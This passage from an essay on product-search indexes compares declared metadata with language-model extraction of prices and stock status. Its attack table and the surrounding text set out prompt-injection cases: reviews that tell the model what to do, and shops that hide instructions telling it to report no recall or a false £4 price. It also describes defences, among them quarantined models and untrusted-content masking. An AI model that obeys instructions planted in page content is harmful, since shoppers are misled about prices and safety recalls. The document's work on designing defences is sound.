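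Crawlers can't fetch pages from some sites, so an index can't extract prices from those sites with either a metadata parser or a language model. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried the home pages of 555 merchant sites, using two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the page at 105 of the sites, including 29% of retail sites and 43% of the 35 travel sites. The researchers also assessed four large merchants in more detail, and three refused the programs access to their offer pages.

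Declared metadata also moves work from the index to the publisher. An index pays for every page its model reads. With markup, the publisher has to spend time on setup and maintenance, although a platform can do this once for thousands of shops. Interfaces such as MCP and NLWeb need more development work, so Steiner and colleagues consider their widespread adoption uncertain. A large retailer can have its own staff do the work, but a small shop usually has to wait for its platform to support the new interface.

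The companies that define a vocabulary decide which properties an index can compare, as in Doctorow's washing machine example. A small index could define a field for ease of repair, but few shops would fill it in because the index would send them so little traffic.

When an index relies on declared metadata, publishers gain control over how it describes them. This is often reasonable, since the kettle shop has good grounds to prefer its own current price to a model's misreading of the page. But the reviews that contain the injected instruction are also the only part of the page where people other than the shop describe the kettle, so leaving them out to stop the attack also removes the complaints.

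### Combining code and models

An index can combine declared metadata with extraction, as Google does in Merchant Center. If a shop's declared price, availability or condition is missing or incorrect, Google updates it using extractors based on statistics and machine learning. Google may stop using markup that turns out to be inaccurate, and it may reject a product if it can't determine one of these values. It says these updates are meant to correct temporary errors in a small percentage of a shop's products, not to replace accurate data from the shop.

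*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design to protect agents that need to see a whole page. The design hides the parts that the site's owner can't vouch for, such as reviews and advertisements, and shows the agent labelled placeholders instead. If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it queries a quarantined model, which may return only a typed value.

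On ten test websites, three agents completed tasks about as often with this protection as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, no attack succeeded. The design assumes that the site's owner is honest, but an index can't assume that. The design also requires labels showing which parts of a page are untrusted. The researchers needed 15 to 30 rules per site to label three real websites by hand, though they also had a model infer the labels from the page's structure after removing its text.

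An index that holds both kinds of data still needs to compare them. In Search Engine Journal, Williams-Cook describes a Google results page where the AI Overview said a car dealership was not closed, while Google's own business listing marked it as permanently closed. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a simple check of the status field could have caught the contradiction.

### The kettle page under a mixed design

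An index could process the kettle page in five steps:

1. **Read the declared fields.** Code takes the price, currency and availability from the JSON-LD and discards the description.
2. **Find the visible price.** A layout classifier like Pinterest's finds the price that shoppers see.
3. **Ask about the shop's own text.** A quarantined model reads the page without the reviews and answers two questions: which stock status the page shows, from a fixed list, and whether there is a recall notice, yes or no.
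4. **Score the reviews.** In separate prompts, a quarantined model gives each review a score from 0 to 10, and code takes the median.
5. **Compare.** If the prices and stock statuses agree, code marks the record as confirmed. If they don't, it fetches the page again, and if the conflict remains, it marks the value as unconfirmed. If the model reports a recall notice, a person checks the page.

No model writes text into the record or replaces a declared value with its own answer. The table shows what happens to various errors and attacks, assuming the software separates the reviews correctly.

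| Problem | What each part does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer injects an instruction | Steps 1 to 3 skip the reviews, but the model in step 4 may obey | One review's score may be wrong, which barely moves the median of many |
| A reviewer invents a safety award | The model in step 4 may believe it | The award stays out of the record, but one score may be too high |
| The shop puts an instruction in its JSON-LD description | Code discards the description | The instruction has no effect |
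| The shop declares £4 and displays £40 | The classifier finds £40 | Code marks the price as unconfirmed |
| The shop declares and displays £4, then charges £40 | The two prices agree | The index confirms a false price |
| The page has a recall notice that the JSON-LD lacks | The model in step 3 reports it | A person checks the page |
| The shop hides an instruction to report no recall | The model in step 3 may obey | The index may miss the recall |
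| The shop doesn't mention the recall anywhere | No part can find it | The index misses the recall |

The classifier in step 2 matters because a dishonest shop can write both the JSON-LD and the text that a model reads. If a language model checked the price instead, the shop could declare £4, display £40 and hide an instruction to report £4. The index would then treat the matching values as confirmation. With the classifier, the shop has to display the false price where shoppers will see it.

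Checking an official recall list would catch the last two problems in the table without a language model, if software could match the kettle to an entry. The kettle's JSON-LD contains only the shop's product code, so the index would need to find a barcode or model number elsewhere.

The index also has to limit what it does automatically when a page and its metadata disagree. If a reported recall automatically removed the kettle from search results, a competitor could post a review containing a fake recall notice, and an honest shop's product would disappear if the index failed to separate the review from the shop's own text. The competitor gains much less if the index lowers its confidence and asks a person to check.

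People can't check every conflict, though. If declared prices were wrong as often as in Pinterest's test, an index of 100 million products with declared prices would have about 10 million conflicts. A person who checked 500 a day would need 20,000 working days. Most conflicts are likely to come from faulty templates, which repeat an error across a site. The index could therefore group conflicts by site and have someone inspect a few pages from each group. If the inspection confirmed the error, the index could ignore that site's declared prices until the shop fixed the template.

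Running a model on every page would also give up much of the saving in computation that made metadata attractive. To run the model on fewer pages, code could search the visible text for words such as "recall" or "overheat" and run step 3 only on pages that contain them. This search would miss a notice containing only "please stop using this kettle".
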